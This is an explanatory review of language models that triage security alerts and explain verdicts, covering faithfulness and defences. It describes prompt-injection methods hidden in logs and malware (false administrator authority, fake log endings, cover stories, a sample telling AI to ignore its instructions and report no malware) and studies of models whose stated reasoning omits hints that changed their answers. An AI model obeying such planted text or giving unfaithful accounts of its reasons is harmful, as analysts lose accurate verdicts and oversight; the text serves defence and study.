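Many security tools now use a language model, a program trained to produce text, to explain alerts in ordinary sentences. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) names Microsoft Security Copilot and Google Security AI Workbench as systems that apply such models to logs and alerts. *ALIBI* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2026) names VirusTotal Code Insight, which summarises code, and Copilot in Microsoft Defender as systems that deal with suspicious files. Some systems are agents, in which the model can also call other programs. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tests agents that start from one alert, search the organisation's logs and decide whether a person should investigate further.

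### Rewording reasons or writing them

In some tools, a separate detector makes the decision and the language model only rewords the explainer's results. *HiFi-XAI* (Awasthi, Vediya and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach to network intrusion detection. An explainer based on Shapley values picks the ten most important features, and a version of Google's small Gemma 2B model, trained further on descriptions of attacks, turns them into text. The language model can't change the detector's decision. It also receives a list of features instead of raw logs, so an attacker has little opportunity to insert a sentence into its input.

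The text can still go beyond the evidence. One sample output describes a slow theft of data meant to avoid detection, but packet sizes and timings alone can't show what an intruder intended. The team compared 100 outputs with explanations written by people and reported a similarity of 0.99 out of 1 on one measure and 0.91 on another, but they didn't check the text against the attributions. A sentence that wrongly said "low" instead of "high" could still score well because only one word would differ.

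In other tools, the language model generates both the verdict and the reasons for it from the evidence, so the text is not based on a computed explanation. *Client-Side Zero-Shot LLM Inference for Comprehensive In-Browser URL Analysis* (2025) reports a case in which the model cited a request for credit-card details as a reason, although the phishing page contained no such request.

### Instructions hidden in the evidence

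A language model receives its instructions and the evidence as one stream of text, and it may treat part of the evidence as an instruction. Attackers exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text where a model will read and act on it. They can place text in many kinds of security data, such as the wording of a phishing email, the name of a malicious file or the username in a failed login. The defender's logging then passes the text to the model. Unlike the numerical input attacks described earlier, prompt injection requires no gradients and no copy of the model.

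Pandey and Bhujang tested prompt injection on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They generated artificial logs of attacks and added text to one field in each of 120 malicious records. The model had to classify each record, summarise it or recommend a response. Ordering the model to ignore its instructions never changed a classification, and disguising the order as encoded data failed on every task. Injection worked much better when the added text was attributed to an administrator (false authority) or imitated the end of the log followed by an official verdict (false structure).

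The table shows how often these two attacks succeeded. The first defence marks each field as untrusted data, and the other two add a keyword filter or a fixed set of permitted answers.

| Attack | Task | No defence | Marking | Marking and filter | Marking and fixed answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False authority | Classify | 68% | 15% | 22% | 33% |
| False authority | Summarise | 49% | 44% | 35% | 24% |
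| False authority | Recommend a response | 34% | 11% | 21% | 20% |
| False structure | Classify | 17% | 17% | 22% | 16% |
| False structure | Summarise | 96% | 75% | 27% | 38% |
| False structure | Recommend a response | 39% | 37% | 8% | 10% |

Summaries were the most vulnerable. Without a defence, false structure corrupted 96% of them. The model left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. No summary explicitly labelled the record benign, so a monitoring program that looks only for changed verdicts would miss the corruption.

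Pandey and Bhujang report that the average attack success rate fell from 26.6% without a defence to 11.8% with fixed answers. These averages include the disguised orders, which never worked. For the two attacks in the table, the average fell from about 50% to about 24%. The experiment used one small model, and the attacker couldn't adjust the text after seeing the results, so these rates may not apply to current products.

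### Malware that addresses an AI analyst

Malware authors have begun trying this too. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) described a half-finished Windows program called Skynet, which somebody had uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025. It contained text telling any AI that read it to forget its instructions and report that it had found no malware. The attempt failed when Check Point tested the sample on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, which both continued the analysis.

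A year later, SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) described a more elaborate attempt in a Mac backdoor that the company links to North Korea. The program contains 38 fake system messages about problems such as expired logins and a lack of memory. They imitate the analysis software's messages, apparently to make an AI agent stop or refuse the analysis. This would be an attack on availability, since the analyst would get neither a verdict nor an explanation. SentinelLABS gives no test results, so the sample shows that attackers are trying this method but not whether it works.

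Choi and colleagues added a false cover story to malicious programs, in a section that the computer never executes. The story contained no instructions to the model. It described the program as a legitimate security product and gave innocent reasons for its suspicious behaviour. They tested the method on 35 Windows samples that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly classified as malicious before the change.

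| Model | Benign | Suspicious or unknown | Malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30 | 1 | 4 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 25 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 | 15 | 20 |

Direct orders to Gemini changed none of the 35 verdicts to benign. The cover story changed 30 and also corrupted the explanation. The suspicious evidence was still visible, but Gemini explained it as normal behaviour for a security product. Claude often identified the story itself as suspicious. The counts for GPT and Claude need some caution because the 35 files were chosen using Gemini's original verdicts, and may include files that the other two models had already rated as less than malicious.

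When the models still called a file malicious, GPT's stated confidence fell by an average of 0.07 and Claude's by 0.02, on a scale from 0 to 1. The story also fitted some malware better than others. Gemini changed only 16 verdicts to benign on 40 Linux samples, many of which resembled programs that infect small connected devices.

Written explanations can help an attacker improve text meant to mislead a detector. *ALIBI* (2026), which is unrelated to the other work of the same name, describes an attack in which the attacker adds misleading comments to vulnerable code, reads the detector's explanation and revises the comments until the detector accepts the code.

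### Why a fluent reason may not be the real one

A written explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the verdict, whether or not it is correct. *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations* (2026) scored the correctness of explanations of real attacks by comparing them with descriptions of what had happened, and the averages ranged from 3.79 to 4.64 out of 5. An accurate explanation can still be unfaithful, for example if the model flagged the attack only because of a suspicious filename. Conversely, *Beyond True or False* (2026) discusses reports that correctly call code vulnerable but give the wrong cause.

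Researchers can't directly observe what produced a language model's answer, so they test whether its explanation is faithful by changing the input. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) asked 12 openly available models 498 multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. If a model switched to that answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and a faithful explanation would mention the hint. There were 10,276 such switches to check.

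The models' reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. When the hint claimed that the model had chosen the same answer in an earlier conversation, the rate was only 35.5%. A triage agent that sees its own earlier verdict on an alert receives a similar hint.

The final answers were much less informative than the reasoning before them. A rougher keyword check found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An analyst who sees only the final answer may therefore miss a reason the model gave in its reasoning.

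These percentages depend heavily on the method. Scoring the same cases a second way gave an overall rate of 82.6% instead of 69.7%. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of hints in Young's test but 39% in an earlier test by Chen and colleagues, which used less explicit hints. The results show that unfaithful reasons are common, but not how common they are in a SOC, because none of the questions involved security alerts.

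*Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that answers were less faithful to the stated reasoning when the model was less certain, with correlations between 0.33 and 0.80. If this also holds for alerts, the written reasons will be least reliable in ambiguous cases, where analysts need them most. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that asking a model for reasons may also affect its decision. Vendors should therefore measure a detector's accuracy with explanations switched on if customers will use it that way.

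### Protections and the attackers they have faced

Researchers have tested some protections against prompt injection, mostly with attack text that they wrote in advance and didn't adapt to the defence.

| Protection | Tested on | Attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Marking evidence as data | Artificial logs, real malware, harmless test programs | Fixed text |
| Filtering suspicious text | Artificial logs, test programs | Fixed text, and text adapted to the filter |
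| Linking claims to records | Harmless test programs | Fixed text |
| Comparing reasons with attributions | 40 emails | None |
| Checking tool requests outside the model | Harmless test programs | Fixed text |
| Human approval, access checks on documents | Not tested in these experiments | – |

### Separating evidence from instructions

In *When Binaries Talk Back*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) tested several of these protections on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 as the models helped with reverse engineering (working out what a compiled program does). One test used 20 small programs containing planted text meant to make the models request an unsafe action. The models requested it in 35 of 40 cases when the text was mixed with the rest of the prompt, and in 15 of 40 when the system presented the text only as data.

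Choi and colleagues got a similar improvement by instructing Gemini to treat everything in a file as an unverified claim. Gemini then misclassified 15 of the 35 malicious files as benign, down from 29. Marking evidence as data is therefore worthwhile, but a company can't rely on it alone.

A program outside the model can check some claims. If a file contains the name of a well-known software company, the program can test whether the file has a valid digital signature from that company, then pass the result to the model in a separate field. Choi and colleagues recommend this check but didn't test it. It would catch a false claim about who made the file, though a signed file can still be malicious.

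Filters are easier for an attacker to avoid. Santos-Grueiro summarises the tests in *Investigating Detection and Obfuscation of Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026), where filtering caught all 20 attacks in lists of a program's text but only 15 of 24 in its reconstructed code. Attacks adapted to the filter's classifier evaded it in 13 of 20 cases. *Automatically Attacking Software Reverse Engineering AI Agents* (2026) describes a program that searches for effective text, so attackers don't have to write each attempt by hand. *Your Agent is More Brittle Than You Think* (2026) found that several defences even made general-purpose agents more susceptible to injection.

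### Linking each claim to a record

A tool can require the model to cite the identifier of a log entry or other record for every claim. For the phishing link, the model would cite the domain's registration record to support the claim "the domain is young". A program outside the model then checks that the record exists and that this kind of record can support this kind of claim. If the model invents a record, the check fails because the program can't find it.

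Several records may still contain only one piece of evidence. For example, an attacker could put a phrase suggesting password theft into a program that steals nothing. If three analysis tools each display the phrase, the model may cite all three results as if they confirmed one another. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, a check that counted such records separately accepted 23 of 40 false claims. A stricter check, which counted records from the same place in the program only once, accepted none. Both checks accepted all 40 properly supported claims.

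The results were similar with output from three real analysis tools. The first check accepted all 32 false claims, while the stricter one accepted none and kept all 32 supported claims. The stricter check recognises only connections that the system has recorded, and the tests didn't cover an attacker who plants the same idea in several apparently unrelated places.

The checked claims must also be the only ones the analyst sees. In all 32 cases, the model repeated the false claim in a free-text part of the report that the check didn't cover. Santos-Grueiro fixed this by having an ordinary program assemble the final report from the checked claims.

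**Calculating the verdict from the claims** makes the explanation part of the decision. Choi (2026), in *MARS*, presents a malware system in which the language model lists claims, each with a category and a severity from 1 to 5, and a fixed formula adds them up:

score = Σ (category weight × severity multiplier)

Suppose the model lists suspicious system calls (2.2 × 1.25 = 2.75) and signs that the program starts automatically with the computer (2.0 × 1.0 = 2.0), for a total score of 4.75. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the tested models, a file is benign if it scores below 2.575 and malicious if it scores 5.15 or higher, so this one is suspicious. An analyst can see how much each claim contributed, and can recalculate old verdicts with new weights without running the model again.

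But the claims used in the formula can still be false. If a cover story led the model to add a strong "benign indicator" (−1.5 × 1.5 = −2.25), the score would fall to 2.5 and the verdict would become benign, so the explanation would match the formula but still be wrong.

The method also lowers accuracy. On 1,195 programs, all six language models did better when they gave the verdict directly, by 3.7 to 20.9 percentage points. In a separate test, removing certain indicators from the evidence increased missed malware more for the claim-based system than for the direct one. These results are good evidence against using these particular categories and weights when a company needs only a verdict, though a better formula might narrow the gap.

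### Comparing the text with computed attributions

A program can check a tool that rewords attributions by comparing each sentence with the numbers. In the phishing example, it should reject an explanation that gives a long address as a reason for the alert, because address length contributed −0.2 and the address was short. It should also reject any reason that doesn't correspond to a feature. The vendor could avoid most of these errors by using a fixed sentence for each feature instead of a language model, if analysts don't mind repetitive text.

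The comparison is harder when the language model makes the decision itself. One method, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each part of the input contributed to the verdict and to the written explanation, then measures how well the two sets of contributions match. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) tried this on 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails. Wizard 7B had a low match of 0.12 for phishing emails but identified 80% of them. Two Llama models with more consistent explanations identified only 40% and 30%.

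A close match therefore does not show that a detector is good. It may not expose prompt injection either, because planted text that controls both the verdict and the explanation could contribute heavily to both. Showing analysts which words mattered most might reveal the planted text, but this small test included no attacks.

### Limiting what an agent can do

An agent that only investigates alerts should have read-only tools, so that it can search logs but can't delete files, disconnect computers or change settings. Read-only access doesn't prevent leaks. If the agent can open web addresses, injected text might get it to include private log data in a request to an attacker's site, so the company should also restrict outgoing connections.

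The model also shouldn't decide which actions are permitted. In Santos-Grueiro's design, it can only propose an action, and a separate program checks the proposal against a list of permitted tools, the permitted settings and what the analyst has authorised. This program refused all 15 unsafe requests that remained after the system marked the planted text as data, and allowed all 40 matching requests that came from the analyst. Rewording an injection shouldn't affect these fixed rules, but an attacker could look for a permitted action that does harm.

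Some products take action as well as investigate. According to Darktrace, a security company and Microsoft partner, Microsoft's Perception system includes agents that fix problems as well as agents that triage alerts. Before a consequential action, a person should check the original records and approve the exact command. A summary from the model that proposed the action isn't enough, because the same injected text may have influenced both.

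Requiring approval for actions doesn't protect against a false recommendation to do nothing. Pandey and Bhujang therefore suggest that a model should recommend inaction only if a program can verify the evidence for it. In practice, the company could require approval to close a serious alert. Pandey and Bhujang didn't test their suggestion, and it would leave analysts with more alerts to review.

### Retrieved documents and memory

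Agents often search old tickets and internal manuals for context. If an agent searches through its own account and that account can read everything, an analyst could use the agent to read another customer's incidents. Before any text reaches the model, the search system should apply the permissions of the analyst who asked, as the ticket system would. Telling the model to keep a document secret can't replace this check, because injected text might override the instruction. The argument for this control comes from ordinary computer security.

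A document the analyst is allowed to read can still contain an attack. *NetInjectBench* (2026) lists tickets and operating manuals among the places where attackers can hide instructions, so the agent should treat retrieved text as evidence too, and not follow instructions it contains.

An injection can have a lasting effect if an agent saves the false claim to memory. For example, if it saves a note that an administrator has approved a program, it may rely on that note when the program appears again. Each note should therefore include its source and a status such as "unverified", and the agent should need new evidence to change the status. In Santos-Grueiro's test, all 16 unverified notes kept their status when the system retrieved them. Neither model tried to upgrade a note without new evidence, so the test didn't show whether the system would have blocked such a change. As with training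 data, recording the source also lets the company find and delete anything that came from a ticket with injected text.

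## Testing the protections and monitoring the system in use

Researchers have mostly tested these protections one at a time, often against attackers who didn't expect them. A company that installs several still has to find out whether they work in its own product and keep working over time.

### An acceptance test in five steps

The evaluator should work from the company's threat table and start with the checks that the others depend on. For example, the evaluator should confirm that the right model is running before attacking it, because a week of attacks on the wrong model would be wasted.

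1. **Try the permissions and signatures.** The evaluator logs in under each role and attempts what that role forbids, such as requesting explanations from the mail gateway's account or replacing the reference data without a second person's approval. The evaluator then changes one weight in a copy of the model, and one record in a copy of the reference data. The software should refuse to load either.
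2. **Replay stored cases.** The system processes old inputs again and should return the recorded decisions and explanations, apart from rounding. The cases need their original feature values, because a domain that was young in January is no longer young in June.
3. **Compare a new version with the approved one.** An update should change some answers, so the company decides beforehand how much change it will accept. An engineer then has to account for the changes in individual cases, since two versions with equal accuracy can disagree on many files.
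4. **Attempt the attacks in the threat table.** The testers should know which defences they face, and should use files that still run and traffic that real software could send.
5. **Show analysts altered explanations** and count how many they notice.

### What the measures miss

Two numbers are common for comparing explanations. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked features that two explanations have in common. Rank correlation compares the whole order. In Spearman's version, n is the number of features and d is the difference between a feature's two ranks:

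ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The result is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. The table shows both measures for the phishing link, before and after carefully selected reference data pushed "young domain" down the list.

| Feature | Approved value | Rank | Altered value | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young domain | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 3 |
| Trusted certificate | 0.75 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| No HTTPS | 0.7 | 3 | 1.0 | 2 |
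| Long URL | −0.2 | 4 | −0.05 | 4 |

The top-two overlap is 50%, but the top-three overlap is 100% because the same three features have changed places. The evaluator should therefore set k to the number of reasons on the analyst's screen and also check their order using the rank correlation, which is 0.4 here (Σd² = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6).

Rank correlation works much less well with many features. Suppose an attacker moves the most important of a malware detector's 2,351 features to last place, and the others each move up one place. The correlation is still 1 − 6/2,352 = 0.997. Neither measure uses the size of the values, and if the ranking ignores signs, changing 1.6 to −1.6 affects neither measure.

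The fooling rate is the share of attempted attacks that produce the explanation the attacker wanted. It depends on how strong the attack was and what counted as success. It can look excellent even when the decisions are wrong, as with the dual attacks in Noppel's image experiment.

Evaluators of a tampering alarm should report its true-positive rate (the share of attacks it catches) at a fixed, low false-positive rate. A SOC with 3,832 alerts a day would get about 192 false alarms at a rate of 5%, and about four at 0.1%. The same measure suits privacy attacks. Oksuz and colleagues point out that an attack might identify 1% of training records with great confidence and do no better than chance on the rest. If half the test records came from the training data, its overall accuracy would be only 50.25%, which makes it look harmless. They recommend reporting results at a false-positive rate of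 1%, and at 0.1% or lower if there are enough test records. These results apply only to the attacks tested.

**A constant explanation** would score well on most of these measures. Suppose an explainer returned "young domain, no trusted certificate, no HTTPS" for every link. Its overlap between versions would be perfect, and no input could distort it, but an analyst would learn nothing about the link. The Explainability Stability Index is undefined for such an explainer, because it divides the drift by a maximum of zero. To rule this out, the evaluator can also compare the explanations of unrelated links. If the overlap averages 95% both between two versions and between unrelated links, the first figure is not evidence of a good explainer, because the explainer gives nearly the same explanation for every link.

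### What 300 unchanged cases show

Suppose the evaluator draws 300 cases at random from last month's links, replays them and finds no unexpected change. If a share p of all such cases had changed, the chance of drawing 300 unchanged ones would be (1 − p)^300, which is 4.9% for p = 1%. The 95% upper bound on the share of changed cases is therefore about 1%. With no changes found, this bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of cases, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. If one of the 300 had changed, the bound would rise to about 1.6%.

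The bound holds only for cases like those in the sample, and it doesn't hold if someone picked the cases by hand. It gives almost no information about a backdoor whose trigger is absent from the sample. If one link in a million contains the trigger by accident, a sample of 300 links has a 0.03% chance of including it, and a sample of 30,000 has a 3% chance. The attacker could also send a thousand messages containing the trigger tomorrow, even if the trigger was rare last month.

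Noppel warns that a dormant backdoor may be detectable only once somebody triggers it, so finding a change in a model is more informative than finding none. On clean apps, his backdoored Android detector shared 88.3% of its top ten features with the untampered model. A company that had the untampered model would have noticed differences after comparing the two on a few apps.

### Auditing with inputs that could exist

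Random cases from real traffic also can't show how a model behaves on the impossible inputs that LIME and SHAP create, which scaffolding attacks rely on. El-Mahmoud and colleagues designed an audit for intrusion detectors that addresses this. It begins with a list of rules for valid network records. For example, durations can't be negative, and TCP-only flags must be zero for other traffic.

The team proved that two models will get the same explanation if the explainer queries them only with inputs that obey the rules and their outputs match on all such inputs. For explainers that use gradients, the gradients must match too. The phishing detector has 16 possible inputs, four of which combine a trusted certificate with no HTTPS. A wrapper that returns the model's true outputs on the other 12 and false outputs on those four could distort an ordinary SHAP explanation, but it couldn't affect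 an explainer that never queries those four.

El-Mahmoud and colleagues built restricted versions of LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the related method DeepLIFT, and tested them on four datasets with three types of model. They scored each explainer on six criteria, including how well it matched the model, how repeatable it was and how much computation it needed. They kept the scores separate so that a good score on one criterion couldn't hide a bad score on another.

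In six of 12 comparisons, ordinary LIME listed exactly the same top features every time it ran. In those six, the restricted version's average overlap between runs was only 0.575, so the perfect repeatability had depended on how LIME generated its artificial inputs. This doesn't show that the restricted explanations are more accurate, because the restricted version changed both the sampling and the correction of invalid records, and more varied samples alone could lower repeatability.

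A company could compare ordinary and restricted explanations and investigate large differences, although these also occur in models that nobody has tampered with. In five of the 12 LIME comparisons, the measured relationship between a feature's importance and its effect on the score changed sign. An untampered model's outputs for impossible inputs can be arbitrary because its training did not cover them.

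The audit also gave investigators some help with altered traffic. After an ordinary evasion attack, restricted LIME placed 38.4% of the altered features in its top three, compared with 20.0% for the standard version. The altered features still ranked only about 41st on average, so the results can help an analyst investigate an attack but aren't suitable for triggering alerts.

The guarantee doesn't cover a wrapper that recognises artificial inputs that satisfy the rules, or a backdoor that works on valid traffic. It only partly covers the restricted version of SHAP for trees, which controls the reference data but not every query. El-Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test attacks aimed at the explanations or measure how often ordinary explainers violate the rules. At about 1.7 seconds per explanation, restricted LIME could recompute a SOC's 1,460 daily explanations in roughly 41 minutes, so computing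 time is not a major obstacle.

### Whether analysts notice a false explanation

Most of the evidence on how people react to false explanations comes from outside security. The main exception is a randomised trial at Microsoft. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) gave 167 professional analysts 25 reported emails each. One group of 52 worked without the company's AI agent, while another group of 56 saw its verdicts and could open a file containing its reasons. In every queue, Bono changed the agent's verdict on one malicious email to "not malicious" and supplied a plausible justification. Analysts with the agent missed 46% of these emails, compared with 17% for those without it.

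The verdict and the reasons changed together, so the trial can't show how much of the 29-point gap the false reasons caused. Some analysts may never have opened the file. The analysts also knew that the agent's "not malicious" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, so trusting them was fairly sensible. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, the two groups made mistakes at similar rates (54% and 48%).

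Bono concludes that analysts needn't review emails the agent has cleared, because they usually agree with it. That is reasonable if the agent's errors are rare accidents, but it is a poor rule where tampering is a concern. The analysts still caught more than half of the falsely cleared emails, all of which would have been missed without a review.

In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) isolated the effect of the explanation by keeping the model the same. They asked 41 law students whether they would trust a bail-decision model that relied on race and gender. Only 9.1% of those who saw the model itself trusted it, compared with 88% of those who instead saw an explanation that left out race and gender and mentioned previous jail terms and missed court dates. The false explanation predicted the model's decisions correctly 98.2% of the time because other features were correlated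 with race and gender. High fidelity, meaning agreement with the model's decisions, therefore does not prove that an explanation gives the real reasons. Each group had only about ten people, and they judged a whole model, which is closer to choosing a detector than to sorting alerts.

People who already know something about a subject seem harder to fool. In *When AI Persuades*, 205 people answered general-knowledge questions with help from an AI that was often wrong. Participants who relied on the AI's explanation rated their trust at 4.53 out of 7 for wrong answers and 4.59 for right ones. Those who relied on what they already knew rated it at 4.47 for wrong answers and 5.76 for right ones. The most persuasive false explanations tended to cite sources or statistics in a neutral tone, as good incident reports do.

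A change in an explanation's score may also not match its effect on people. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people charts with highlighted regions and asked them to predict an AI's decisions. The highlighting overlapped the region the AI used by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. Predictions were worse at 70% than at 100%, but no worse at 55% than at 70%. The result for 85% was inconclusive, and the study doesn't show that this overlap would be safe under attack, because its errors weren't designed to support a false conclusion, whereas an attacker would alter the 15% that matters. Participants' ratings of their own understanding tracked their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, so asking analysts whether an explanation was helpful is a weak test.

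The SOC professionals whom Rastogi and colleagues surveyed and interviewed said they would accept less accurate tools if the explanations seemed relevant and backed by evidence. One interviewee said that extra information that was right 60% of the time would still save time, because experience would show when to doubt it. Experience can help analysts spot errors with a recognisable pattern, but an attacker can make a false explanation resemble the ones they have learned to trust. The survey included pictures of possible dashboards, and some interviewees judged explanations written by a language model, but the study did not observe how analysts handled a falsified alert. It also recruited partly through participants' contacts.

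The company therefore has to run its own test. Analysts could judge old alerts twice, before and after reading the explanation, with half the explanations genuine and half altered. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces (2026)* calls a change of mind after reading the explanation a "decision reversal". The company should compare how many correct judgements become wrong after altered explanations with how many do after genuine ones. Counting all reversals would mislead, because a good explanation should also change some minds. If fifteen analysts judge 20 alerts each, the 300 judgements aren't independent, since one careless analyst would account for 20 of them. The test should use copies of closed alerts so that nobody dismisses a real attack.

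### Telling an attack from ordinary drift

Explanations also change without tampering. As phishers adopt new tricks and customers install new software, the data gradually stops resembling the training set, which engineers call drift. To distinguish drift from tampering, the company can keep some of its stored cases as controls and replay them every day with their original feature values. Drift can't change the results for these cases because their inputs are fixed.

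| Control cases | Live alerts | More likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Reasons shift slowly across many customers | Drift |
| Unchanged | Reasons shift suddenly in files from a few sources | A new campaign, or inputs designed to distort explanations |
| Same scores, different explanations | Any | A change to the explainer, its settings or the reference data |
| Different scores | Any | A change to the model or to the software that runs it |

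Suppose the control link still scores 3.0, but the value for "young domain" has fallen from 1.6 to 0.4. The model probably hasn't changed, so the engineer should check the reference data first. A fall in this value might be legitimate. For example, if young domains had risen from 20% to 35% of the links in customers' mail and the company had updated its reference data accordingly, the value would have fallen to 2.0 × (1 − 0.35) = 1.3. The engineer needs a record that somebody approved the update and a new random sample of links to confirm the 35%. The Wald test alone could miss a carefully chosen sample.

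The control cases can't reveal an unknown trigger because they don't contain it. An insider who knows which cases are controls could make the system answer them correctly and tamper with its other answers, so the company should keep the list secret and replace some of the cases regularly. A patient attacker might also change live inputs slowly enough to imitate drift.

Monitoring should cover settings and queries as well. Every hour, a program can compare the hashes of the running model, explainer, settings and reference data with the approved hashes. A mismatch without an approved update needs immediate attention, even if the explanations look normal. An account that requests many explanations of nearly identical files is also a warning sign, because an attacker looking for a way past the detector would do the same. Delays matter too. The prototype in *PROVEX* took about 30 seconds to compute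 an explanation without its graphics processor, so a burst of alerts would have left analysts waiting.

A strange explanation isn't always a sign of tampering. *PROVEX* once flagged rare but harmless maintenance activity, and the explainer correctly reported why the oversensitive model had flagged it. Noppel recommends collecting suspicious inputs over time and regularly testing the model on the whole set. One odd file may mean nothing, but if the model labels 40 malicious files harmless when they contain the same string, the company has probably found a trigger.

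### Responding to a suspected attack

To preserve evidence, an engineer first copies the running model, explainer, settings, reference data and logs, and records their hashes, before anyone makes repairs. Reinstalling the approved version immediately would fix the visible problem but destroy the best evidence of its cause. If the attacker is still active, the company may have to cut off access first, but it should disable the account used in the attack rather than delete it.

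To revoke an attacker's access, the company has to change the account's password, end its open sessions and replace any access keys the account could read. If the attacker might have obtained a signing key, customers need to stop accepting signatures made with it, even on files that look genuine.

The company then restores a version from before the attack began and repeats the acceptance test. It should restore the whole explanation pipeline, because a clean model with altered reference data would still give "young domain" a value of 0.4. A customer of a cloud service usually can't do this itself, so its contract should give it the right to demand an earlier version. In the meantime, it can use a second detector or send more files to analysts.

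Past alerts need review because analysts may have acted on false information. Rastogi and colleagues recommend storing each explanation with a digital signature, the model version and the time, which lets the company find every explanation the suspect version produced. A program can recompute those explanations with the restored version, and analysts can start with the dismissed alerts whose main reasons have changed.

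If the attacker also altered the detector's decisions, reviewing alerts isn't enough, because malicious files that the detector cleared raised no alerts. The company has to scan the cleared files again, starting with any that contain the suspected trigger. If it no longer has the original files, it should search the affected computers for signs of an intrusion.
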